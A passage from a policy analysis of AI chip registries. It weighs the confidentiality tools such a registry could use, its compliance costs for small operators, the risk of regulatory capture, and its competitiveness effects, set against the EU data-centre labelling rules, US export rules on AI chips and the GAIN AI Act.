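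The Commission now wants to publish a little more. Rules it put forward in September would give each site a public label showing its energy and water efficiency, starting in 2027. Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which graded sites A to G and exempted those that support defence and civil protection.

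The label's main energy measure is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A one-megawatt site and a 100-megawatt site can both score 1.2, so a rival learns how efficient a site is without learning its size. A chip registry could also publish ratios that don't reveal size for anything residents have a good reason to see. Chip serial numbers are hardly environmental information, so a rule that kept them secret would probably face a weaker legal challenge than Europe's blanket clause.

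### The US energy survey

The United States may soon have a similar survey. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual form for data centres designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives official estimates of 1,400 filers, 12,200 hours and $1.16 million a year in total. That is about $830 and 8.7 hours per filer, less than half the 20 hours assumed earlier for a short form from C. Official estimates tend to be low, but judging by this one, 20 hours seems reasonable for a simple inventory.

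The notice does not include the questions or specify whether companies must answer. In an April letter to Senator Warren, EIA (2026) described the voluntary pilots, which included questions on electricity use, on-site power generation, cooling, servers, and the building's age and floor area.

EIA would publish only aggregated results, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. Unlike section 705, the Act bars an agency that collects data under its confidentiality pledge from using them for anything but statistics unless the company agrees. EIA therefore could not pass the forms to BIS to help enforce a halt. The survey could show how much AI computing the country has but could not double as a cluster registry. A government that wants records for enforcement has to promise less confidentiality, which may make some companies less willing to answer.

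### Records that reveal less

The easiest way to protect a business's confidential information is not to ask for it. If a registry exists only to find chips in an emergency, it needs to record the site, the owner, and the number and type of chips, but not customers' names or the purpose of a training run.

Publishing only totals is also cheap, but totals can reveal individual figures when few firms contribute. If A and one rival owned all the large clusters in a country and the government published a total of 250,000 chips, A could subtract its own 100,000 and learn that the rival had 150,000. To prevent this, the agency would have to merge small groups or leave some totals out. Publishing only totals also doesn't protect the full records held inside the agency.

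Sealed records address that weakness. The operator encrypts its file, and the government can open it only under set conditions, such as a halt order or a court warrant. Five officials could each hold part of the key, with any three needed to open a file. A yearly test that took 60 staff hours would cost $6,000. The larger problem is that nobody can check a sealed file for mistakes, so the government might not discover wrong addresses until an emergency. Occasional audits would reduce this risk, but each audit would reveal part of the file to an inspector.

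EIA already runs a milder form of restricted access, requiring researchers to complete security agreements before they can use its confidential data. PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data* lists the conditions for working at the agency's headquarters, which include training, a non-disclosure agreement, US citizenship and possibly a background check. EIA expects 20 applicants a year to spend about five hours each on the forms, or $10,000 in total at $100 an hour. EIA's own staff can read the data throughout, so the arrangement protects only against visitors.

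A third-party custodian, such as an audit firm, could hold the records and let the government see them only when the law allowed. Four staff at $240,000 each and a $500,000 computer system would cost about $1.5 million a year. Shared equally, that is about $1,000 each for 1,500 companies but nearly $100,000 each for 15, which is three times the cost of filing if filing takes 333 hours. The custodian would still be a tempting target for thieves, and might have commercial reasons to favour a large client.

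With a cryptographic commitment, only the operator holds the record. The operator runs its list of chips, together with a long random number, through a function that produces a short code, and gives the government only the code. The code reveals nothing about the list, but if the operator later hands over a different list, the codes will not match. The random number is essential for short records, because without it anyone could work out a chip count by trying every number up to a million until one produced the right code.

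A commitment can also cover each server separately. Inspectors could then ask A to open the entries for 300 randomly chosen servers and compare them with the hardware, while the other 12,200 entries stayed secret. The computing costs almost nothing, and a programmer should be able to write the software in a few weeks. But a commitment proves only that the list has not changed, and a list that was false from the start would pass. The operator could also lose the random number, or refuse to open the list during a halt. Penalties for refusal would help, though the government would still not know where the chips were.

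Some checks reveal only a yes or a no. An inspector could count the chips and report only whether the cluster was above the threshold. A zero-knowledge proof does the same mathematically, by showing that a committed number is below a limit without disclosing the number. The software costs more than for a simple commitment, and someone must still check that the committed number is true. The agency would also have to limit how many questions it asks, because it could find any chip count up to 100,000 with 17 yes-or-no answers by halving the range each time.

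### Putting a price on a leak

Exposure is hard to price because companies do not sell these secrets and rarely find out what a leak cost them. A rival that learns of a company's plans may bid sooner for a power connection, and the company may never know why it lost the connection. The harm also depends on who gets the registration file.

A rough estimate is still possible:

expected cost = probability of a leak × value of the secret while it stays current

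Suppose A plans to expand by buying a second $4 billion cluster, and sellers who knew this could charge it 1 percent more. Keeping the plan secret is worth $40 million on the day A files and nothing once A has signed every contract. A leak at a random moment in between would cost A about half that on average, or $20 million. The table shows the same calculation for B and C, assuming each plans to double its hardware.

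| Operator | Average loss if the plan leaks | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| B | $400,000 | $400 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| C | $12,800 | $13 | $130 | $1,300 |

At a 1 percent chance of a leak, A's expected loss is about six times what it spends on filing each year if filing takes 333 hours, but no more than it would lose by waiting an hour and a half for a licence after finishing a cluster. The 1 percent price rise and the leak probabilities are guesses that an analyst should replace when better evidence appears. Most of this cost would disappear if operators reported a cluster only after buying it, but the government would then lose its early warning.

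Security details have to be valued differently, because a leak only makes a theft more likely. If the theft of a model would cost A $1 billion, and a leak of A's security answers raised the chance of theft by half a percentage point, the leak would have an expected cost of $5 million. A 1 percent chance of a leak would then add $50,000 to A's expected cost.

Expected costs also don't show how unevenly losses would be spread over time. If 15 companies like A had plans in one database, a single breach could cost them $300 million, even though the average at a 1 percent annual chance is only $3 million a year. Part of the companies' loss would be a gain for domestic sellers of land, power and chips, so the country would lose less than the companies did. The average is still useful for judging whether a safeguard is worth buying. If the $500,000 portal halved the chance of a breach, it would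 save the 15 companies an average of $1.5 million a year.

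## Checking the burden on smaller developers and cloud firms

At the BIS average of $33,300 a year, filing takes a far larger share of operator C's equipment cost than of A's, because most of the work is fixed. Someone has to read the rule, decide whether it applies and get a lawyer to approve the answers, whether the firm owns 64 chips or 100,000. As a share of hardware value, the yearly cost is:

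F ÷ (p × N) + v ÷ p

A firm's compliance cost as a share of its spending on chips is F/(pN) + v/p, where F is the fixed cost, v the cost per chip, p the price of a chip and N the number of chips. The first term shrinks as the firm grows, but the second is the same for every firm. Timed location signals cost about $3 a chip, and nearly all of that cost is in the second term.

| Yearly cost | A | B | C |
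|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signals, $3.10 a chip | 0.008% | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| Short form, $2,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0025% | 0.08% |
| BIS average, $33,300 | 0.0008% | 0.04% | 1.3% |
| Highest estimate, $815,500 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 32% |

The last row comes from Peko Wan, co-chief executive of the technology company Pundi X. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses*, Wan estimated the staff cost of complying with the 2024 proposal at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The article gives no breakdown. At $100 an hour, even the lower figure would cover 5,700 hours of work, more than the 5,000 hours BIS expected all companies combined to need.

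Comparing compliance costs with hardware value may understate the burden, because firms pay for compliance out of profit. If B rented out every chip all year at $2 an hour, it would take in $35 million. At a 10 percent profit margin, compliance would take about 1 percent of its profit using the BIS average, and 16 to 23 percent using Wan's range. C has no profit. The technician who keeps its cluster running would probably do the 333 hours of compliance work, which would take about a sixth of that person's year.

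### Whether small firms would be covered

Under the 2024 proposal, neither B nor C would have filed anything. BIS argued in the Federal Register that reaching the threshold takes "vast computing power", which small organisations rarely have, and that every company above it was well-resourced. The Commerce Department therefore certified that the rule would have no significant impact on a substantial number of small entities, so it did not have to study the effects on them formally.

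This reasoning holds for the 2024 threshold. A company with 30 employees could have crossed it by renting chips for a very large training job, but it would have needed a lot of money. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a reportable job needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which would cost $259 million at $2 per chip per hour.

BIS could not have said the same at a lower threshold. The proposal described a small business as one with up to $47 million in revenue and 1,500 employees, with lower limits in some industries. B, with $35 million in revenue, could well qualify, and it would have to file if the threshold were 12 million TPP. A threshold of 16 H100s would also cover C, since BIS's definition of a company can include universities. An agency that lowered the threshold that far would probably have to do the study of small operators that BIS avoided.

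### Costs that reach firms below the threshold

A small developer that never files anything itself could still pay more for rented chips if cloud firms pass on the cost of complying. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models. The department estimated that each provider would need 274 hours to learn the rule and set up a programme, then 91 hours a year to update and certify it (Federal Register, 2024). At $100 an hour, that is $27,400 at the start and $9,100 a year. Providers that sell through foreign resellers would have extra work. The department's estimate for the whole industry ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million because it knew little about how many firms would be affected.

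The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small or medium-sized, thought the estimate was far too low. One member calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks. Sign-up systems built to take payments would also have to collect and verify identity documents. The coalition pointed out that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them.

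A set-up cost of a million dollars is $500 for each of B's chips, or about 0.7 percent of the rent when spread over four years. A cloud firm with 100,000 chips could spend ten times as much on set-up, and the cost would be only 0.14 percent of the rent. If large firms set the market price, B would have to absorb most of the difference.

Commerce estimated that checking each customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the coalition cited a survey of banks that put the cost of their checks at $500 to $4,500. Banks have to look for money laundering, so their costs are probably a poor guide to the cost of a simple identity check. But even $39 is about 80 percent of the $48 a student would pay to rent one chip for a day. For a customer that rents 64 chips for a year, a $4,500 check would add only 0.4 percent. A rule aimed at large training jobs would lose almost nothing by exempting small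 accounts from checks.

Small operators can also get cheap computing power by buying used chips, and a transfer registry could slow those sales. Suppose the buyer and seller together spend ten hours on each transfer. That adds $1,000, or 1.25 percent, to the cost of an eight-chip server sold for $80,000, but only 0.005 percent to a $20 million sale of 2,000 chips. If the buyer also had to wait 30 days for approval while the chips sat idle, the delay would cost another 2.5 percent of the price in either sale. Automatic registration would avoid most of this.

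Investors may also worry about rules that do not exist yet. If lenders and shareholders feared that B would one day need a licence, and demanded a return one percentage point higher, B's $80 million of equipment would cost an extra $800,000 a year to finance. That is 24 times its filing cost at the BIS average. The one percentage point is a guess, and nobody has measured such an effect for chip registries. A law that fixed the threshold for several years would reduce investors' worry.

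### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Large companies can do this without writing the rules themselves. Officials need technical advice when they set a threshold or a security standard, and the companies with staff to spare for consultations are mostly the largest. Those companies naturally describe what they already do as good practice, so a rule built on their advice costs them little, while a newcomer has to build the same systems from nothing. Official approval also becomes an advantage once customers and investors expect it.

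An incumbent can gain from a rule that costs it money. If a licence cost the incumbent $10 million a year but kept out a rival that would have taken $20 million of its profit, the incumbent would be better off with the licence. The European clause on data-centre secrecy closely follows Microsoft's proposed wording, which shows that a large company's draft can become law.

The best-known accusation concerning AI chips is that the effect of the January 2025 export rule was regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) made it in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The rule offered a general authorisation to build data centres in most countries, which they expected the biggest American cloud firms to obtain easily. Other firms would have had to seek approval country by country or compete for a capped supply. Applicants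 faced 19 requirements and reviews by four departments, a large fixed cost that favours larger firms.

Yet Patel and colleagues also expected most of the largest newer cloud firms, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, to be unaffected. If so, the rule would have favoured large firms over small ones more than it protected three incumbents from everyone else. The fact that a firm gained from a rule is also weak evidence that it shaped the rule. In 2024, trade groups for the companies that would have had to file with BIS complained about the burden. They had little reason to complain if they saw the filing as a useful barrier to competitors.

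The harm from regulatory capture depends on how much power the scheme gives officials. With a cluster notice, A could gain only from the paperwork imposed on its rivals, and a cost of $33,300 a year will not keep out a firm that can afford $80 million of chips. With a licence, officials can delay or refuse a newcomer, so incumbents could gain a lot. On-chip licences carry the same risk, because an operator needs the authority to approve every renewal.

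### Open-source projects

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* raised a different concern, that reporting duties would discourage people from contributing to open-source models. BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. But volunteers in several countries may develop an open-source model together, and it may be unclear which of them owns it. The center, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, asked BIS to adjust the requirements for such projects.

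This objection to the 2024 questionnaire is fair, but it is much weaker against a chip registry. Even if nobody clearly owns the model, someone bought the chips and someone pays for the electricity. A registry that covered only hardware would not need to trace a project's contributors.

The center also wanted BIS to base the duty on a model's performance instead of the computing power used to train it. That could increase the burden on small developers. A team that trained an unusually good model with little computing power would be exempt under a computing threshold but might have to report under a performance threshold, and it would have to pay for tests to find out.

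### Letting vendors and cloud firms file

Companies further up the supply chain could spare most small operators the work by filing for them. The seller of C's 64 chips could report the buyer, the number of chips and the delivery address from its own invoice. C wouldn't need to file anything until it sold or moved the chips. For rented chips, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud firms use their billing records to report large users where the law requires it.

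If 50 customers each spent 20 hours on a form, at $100 an hour, the total cost would be $100,000. If the cloud firm could produce the same list from its billing system in 100 hours, the cost would fall to $10,000. The firm might pass that on, but each customer would then pay only $200 instead of $2,000.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to the January 2024 proposal, arguing that providers cannot see what customers run on their machines. That is a good reason not to make B certify that a customer is training a particular kind of model, but B can still report that a customer rented 1,000 chips for 90 days. The coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their models, which would keep the cost down but would identify only customers who told the truth.

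Resellers complicate the arrangement because a reseller may have the only record of who is using the chips. It also has good commercial reasons not to show its customer list to a supplier that could approach those customers directly. Letting resellers file with the government would protect the list, but it would put the work on the resellers, many of which are small. Commerce found that about 99 percent of some 1,800 telecommunications resellers had fewer than 500 employees, though it did not know how many sold cloud computing.

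A small developer may also rent chips from a company that builds competing models. The host already knows how many chips the developer uses, so reporting that number gives the host no new information. If the form also asked about plans or safety tests, the developer should be able to send those answers straight to the government.

*Governing Through the Cloud* expects its proposals to have only a limited effect on competition. They would apply to hosts able to support very large clusters and to customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This expectation seems reasonable while the threshold stays high, but the paper leaves a full competition analysis to others.

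### What happened under other rules

No chip registry has run long enough to show its effect on small firms. The closest evidence comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts how firms use personal data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites through 2018 and the outside companies that supplied their advertising, hosting and other technology. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining most. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, but concentration was still 6.3 percent higher in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Regulators issued few fines in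 2018, so the recovery may partly reflect weak enforcement.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. It estimated that the law raised the cost of data by 22 percent on average, and by less for larger firms. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, depending on the industry. The estimate leaves out multinationals and any effect on innovation.

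Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 firms outside the EU and compared those in industries that sold more to European consumers with those in industries that sold less. Profits at the more exposed technology firms fell by 2.1 percent while their sales held steady, which suggests that compliance costs caused the drop. The effect faded after a year, and smaller companies bore most of the burden. Frey and Presidente do not claim to prove that the EU's privacy law caused the fall. A 2022 draft of the paper reported an 8 percent fall in profits across all exposed firms and nearly twice that for small technology companies, so anyone quoting those numbers should check the published version.

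American data suggest that the burden is heaviest for mid-sized firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2024) estimated how much of each firm's wage bill pays for regulatory work, using job descriptions and a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average was between 1.3 and 3.3 percent. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest.

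The smallest firms did well partly because many rules exempt them or require less of them. Firms with more than 500 employees could spread the cost over more staff and hire specialists. A registry without relief for small owners would remove the small firms' advantage but keep the large firms', so C would be worse off than the American averages suggest. The study also does not separately measure the cost of setting up compliance systems, which the coalition expects to be the heaviest burden for small cloud firms.

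The European results apply better to licences than to notices. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because a supplier's mistake could get them into legal trouble. A customer of B would face no such risk if B filed a cluster notice late. But if B could lose a licence and have to switch off its chips, a cautious customer might prefer a bigger host. The GDPR's measured costs are also probably far above those of a notice with a high threshold, because the GDPR limits what millions of firms can do every day, while a notice restricts nobody.

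### Exemptions and what they lose

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to exempt small operators. The Commerce Department refused to do so in its cloud proposal, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to harm the wider network. That argument makes sense for cyberattacks, which may need only one server. It is less persuasive for a registry meant to find clusters that can train leading models, because someone would need thousands of chips from exempt owners to train one.

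Someone could still collect a large number of exempt chips by spreading them across several companies. If the exemption covered owners of up to 500 chips, 20 companies could hold 10,000 chips without filing anything. Counting all chips under common control would stop the obvious version of this, but the agency would have to find out who controlled each company. Cloud customers could split a job between hosts in the same way. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this to bank customers who break up a payment to avoid a reporting limit. It suggests that hosts also watch how fast a customer uses computing power, since a high rate can reveal one part of a larger job.

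Honest firms may also stay just below the threshold, and the number of chips they would give up to do so depends on the cost of complying. Suppose the threshold is 2,000 chips and each extra chip would earn $10,000 in profit over its life. If a notice cost $200,000 over five years, only a firm that wanted fewer than about 20 chips above the threshold would gain by avoiding it. A licence that left the finished cluster idle for 60 days would cost nearly $2,000 for every chip in the cluster, so a firm that wanted up to about 2,490 chips would do better to stay at 1,999. The country would lose some useful computing, and the clusters kept just below the threshold would be missing from the registry.

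Applying for an exemption is itself a fixed cost for firms. Commerce offered to exempt cloud firms from the customer checks if they ran an approved programme against abuse. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that such a programme could be more work than the checks, and that the proposal gave no timetable for decisions. An automatic exemption based on chip count would be much easier to use.

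Short forms give the government more information than exemptions do. C would still report its site, owner and chips, and the government could ask about training plans or security if something looked wrong.

Universities could save more by filing together. Ten laboratories like C would spend 200 hours on separate short forms. A central office that needed 20 hours for the form and two for each laboratory would spend 40, cutting the cost from $20,000 to $4,000. But a joint record might show only the campus, and the office might not hear when a laboratory moved its chips. The law should also specify that filing together does not combine the laboratories' clusters, or the university could cross a threshold that no laboratory had reached.

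Raising the threshold as chips improve would keep the rule from reaching smaller buyers over time. The January 2025 export rule instead fixed its allowance for small orders at about 1,700 H100s' worth of computing power, which Patel and colleagues calculated would cover fewer than 500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. If the threshold rose in line with the computing power a dollar buys, a firm with B's budget would stay on the same side of it. But at the rates of progress that Scher and Thiergart cite for chips and algorithms, after two years the largest exempt cluster could do work that had once needed a cluster 15 times the original limit.

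A government that could not accept such gaps could keep small owners in the registry and pay them for their time. Reimbursing 1,500 operators $2,000 each for completing a short form would cost $3 million a year, plus the cost of processing the claims.

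## Estimating effects on national competitiveness

A scheme that domestic firms of every size can afford might still make a country less competitive with its foreign rivals. Companies could build clusters more slowly, investors could take projects abroad, foreign customers could turn to other suppliers, and allied governments could retaliate or lose trust. Nobody has measured these effects for a chip registry. The nearest evidence comes from US export rules, which block some sales altogether, so it applies better to licences than to registries.

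### Four possible losses

A delay to one cluster hurts its owner, but a delay to every cluster holds back the country. If national computing capacity doubles every year and each new cluster opens d days late, the country always has less capacity than it otherwise would, by a share of:

1 − 2^(−d ÷ 365)

The loss is 5.5 percent for a 30-day delay and 29 percent for a 180-day delay. A notice that a firm files during construction adds no delay, so it causes no such loss. To test whether a rule slows building, an analyst could compare how long finished clusters just above and just below the threshold sit unused. If both groups wait equally long, the cause is probably something else, such as a shortage of power.

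Licence delays are more likely than filing costs to affect where a company builds a cluster. Operator A's cluster might draw 140 megawatts, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity would be worth $12.3 million a year. That difference would cover a year's filing cost of $33,300 in a single day, so A would be very unlikely to choose a country to avoid filing. A 30-day wait for a licence costs $99 million, about as much as the one-cent difference over eight years, and could well affect the choice. Good evidence of relocation would be a cancelled chip order or a surrendered power contract, followed by a similar project from the same company elsewhere. Announcements are weaker evidence because companies often consider several sites at once.

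Lost sales could be the largest effect. If US designers exported three million chips a year at $31,250 each, losing 1 percent of those sales would cost them about $940 million in revenue, roughly 1,900 times what 15 firms would spend on filing at the official estimate. But when chips are scarce, a seller that loses one customer can usually find another and may lose nothing. An analyst should therefore check whether American sellers lost more contracts to foreign suppliers in countries where the rule applied than elsewhere.

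The loss from distrust among allies is the hardest to estimate. The best evidence would be actions that also burden the ally, such as a purchasing rule that excludes American chips or a subsidy for a replacement. Official complaints are weaker evidence because governments can make them easily and often do so to win an exemption.

### Refused exports are not a cost of registration

The most common error in this debate is to attribute the effects of refused exports to registration. Suppose a seller spends $2,000 registering 2,000 chips, and a government then refuses to let it export them for $62.5 million. The refusal cost the seller the $62.5 million sale, while a registry without refusals would have cost it only $2,000.

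The loss came from refusals or waiting if approving every application on the day it arrived would have prevented it.

Cheng expects a registry to make Chinese AI developers less competitive, because better records would help the US enforce its existing export bans. Chip-makers would lose the sales that supply smugglers. The registry would cause this loss, but an estimate should show it separately, since stopping those sales is one of the registry's purposes.

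### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious US attempt to control where AI chips go. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. China and other countries under US arms embargo stayed under the strict controls they already faced. Buyers in all other countries, which made up the middle tier, could get a limited supply through several routes.

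| Route in the middle tier | Limit | In H100s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | A certificate from the buyer |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country to the end of 2027 | 50,000, shared by all licensed buyers | A licence for each sale |
| National approved operator | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Approval of the company for that country |
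| Universal approved operator | 25% of the company's computing power across the middle tier, and 7% in any one country | Depends on the company | One approval for sites worldwide, open only to companies from the top tier |

A US-headquartered operator also had to keep at least half its computing power at home. If A were American and had universal approval, it could have put up to 50,000 of its 100,000 chips abroad, including up to 25,000 in the middle tier and up to 7,000 in any one country there. A middle-tier company that wanted a cluster as big as A's would have needed national approval. The ordinary country limit was half that size, and although BIS could double it for a government that gave security assurances, even the doubled limit was about 99,850 H100s.

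The small-order route was close to a registry. Sellers passed buyers' certificates to BIS and notified it of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, but nobody had to wait for permission. The rest of the rule was a licensing scheme because it imposed caps and required approvals.

Chip-makers attacked the rule at once. Nvidia argued that it would "only weaken America's global competitiveness" and was already hurting US interests, although it would not be enforceable for 120 days. Nvidia's statement included no estimate of lost sales. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that the rule was "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", according to Fortune (2025). The magazine noted that Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than at home, with 17 percent of its revenue coming from China. The Chinese share is a poor measure of what the rule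 would have cost, because the rule did not change China's treatment. Sales to the middle tier would be a better measure. Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule, which is some evidence against the claim that it was written to suit the large cloud firms.

The rule placed several close partners in the middle tier, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) listed 17 of the EU's 27 member states in that tier and reported a complaint by members of the Parliament that the rule divided the single market. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE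 (2025) objected to the unequal treatment of EU members and NATO allies.

A registry without caps would meet the Commission's demand for unlimited purchases, but it might not satisfy DIGITALEUROPE if Polish buyers had to register their chips and German buyers did not. Completing the form might cost a Polish laboratory only $2,000, but the Polish government could still resent Poland being put on a list of less trusted countries.

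The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Kessler told enforcement officials on 13 May 2025 to ignore it, two days before the compliance date. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and allies. Since the limits never took effect, there are no sales or investment figures to show how much harm they would have done or to test Nvidia's forecast.

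Companies then spent 18 months not knowing which parts of the old rule still mattered. A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai describes BIS withdrawing another closely watched chip-export rule in 2026. In March, a different Commerce Department agency launched a programme to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such changes disrupt allies' industrial and AI planning. Even a cheap registry could do similar damage if its rules kept changing, because foreign buyers plan data centres years ahead.

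### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could still rent them in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that loophole. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

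A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the site will give more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under US arms embargo. If B's 2,000 chips were in a data centre outside the United States, B could rent out 758 of them to those companies before crossing the limit. Splitting the chips between sites might not help, because the limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot buy chips for Malaysian customers and then switch them to Chinese customers. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

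Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, so some of these businesses may continue.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption gives researchers an unusually good chance to separate the cost of reporting from the cost of licensing. In a year or two, they could compare American cloud firms in Malaysia, whose purchases need only reports, with local firms that need licences. After allowing for the American firms' greater size, the difference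 would mainly show the effect of licensing. They could also compare the American firms' Malaysian sites with their sites in countries outside the rule, which would mainly show the effect of reporting.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipments. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. If renting chips was helping Chinese developers catch up, blocking it could strengthen the US position even while American companies lost some sales.

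BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. So far the governments affected have cooperated in public. Singapore was studying the rule (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*) and told reporters that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Malaysia told its data centres to comply (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). These responses don't show how the two countries will choose their suppliers in a few years.

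### Early effects in Asia

The price of renting Nvidia's B300, one of its newest chips, fell 7 percent between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. These figures come from an index by Liquid Compute, a New York startup, cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Ronit Jain, the startup's chief executive, said Asian data centres that had planned to serve Chinese companies were trying to sell the spare capacity in the United States.

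The rule may have caused the fall in price, but there are other plausible causes. BIS announced the rule in mid-November, so for about two weeks of the period the index covers, buyers and sellers could only have guessed at its contents. The price had also risen 70 percent from $4.55 over the previous year, so some fall would not be surprising. New data centres may also have opened. The index comes from a single company, which is building an exchange for computing capacity and so has an interest in drawing attention to capacity for sale. New B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which suggests that chips were still scarce.

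Even if the rule caused the whole price drop, the Asian data centres' remaining customers would gain part of what the data centres lost. A developer renting 1,000 B300s all year would save about $4.6 million at the lower price. If the developer were American, the rule would have helped it compete with Chinese rivals by cutting its costs and taking away some of their chips.

Malaysia has more at stake than most countries. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to raise money. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project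 said that up to half of signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen".

That last claim probably overstates the rule's effect. The same source explained that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to secure the price, because the likely profit outweighed the penalty for not using it. Developers might never have built some of that capacity even without the rule. On 24 November the US also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, along with six related firms. Lenders may have become more cautious because of the investigation as well as the new licences.

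None of these losses came from registration. An Asian data centre that lost its Chinese customers would have kept them if the rule had only required it to record who rented its chips, unless the customers left to avoid being recorded.

### Lost sales and the GAIN AI Act

The best argument against restricting chip sales is that foreign customers will eventually buy from someone else. ITIF (2025) points out that China created funds for its chip industry of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first two came before the US began its broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, so China was already trying to replace American chips. But the newest fund is as large as the other two together, and the controls may be part of the reason. Rhodium Group's *All In*, written about the tighter controls of October 2023, describes US policy as a bet that partners will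 eventually go along with it and that China will not find substitutes fast enough to matter.

The GAIN AI Act, a bill senators introduced in November 2025, would require sellers to announce planned chip sales to China and about two dozen other countries, and to let American buyers take the chips first, before they could get an export licence. The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and could not foresee the sale causing one within a year. BIS's January 2026 rule for sales to China already has a similar test for delays to US customers.

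Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the act would hurt the industry it is meant to help. Foreign buyers would offer less because an American company could take the chips at the last minute. Foreign chip-makers could use the public notice of each deal to inform their own bids. Matching a rival's 1 percent discount on a $62.5 million order would cost the American seller $625,000. The American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* adds that shutting chip-makers out of profitable foreign markets could harm innovation at home.

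Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says that donors do not influence its findings. Both companies buy large numbers of chips and might have gained from the bill's priority for American customers, so their interests do not obviously explain the article's conclusion.

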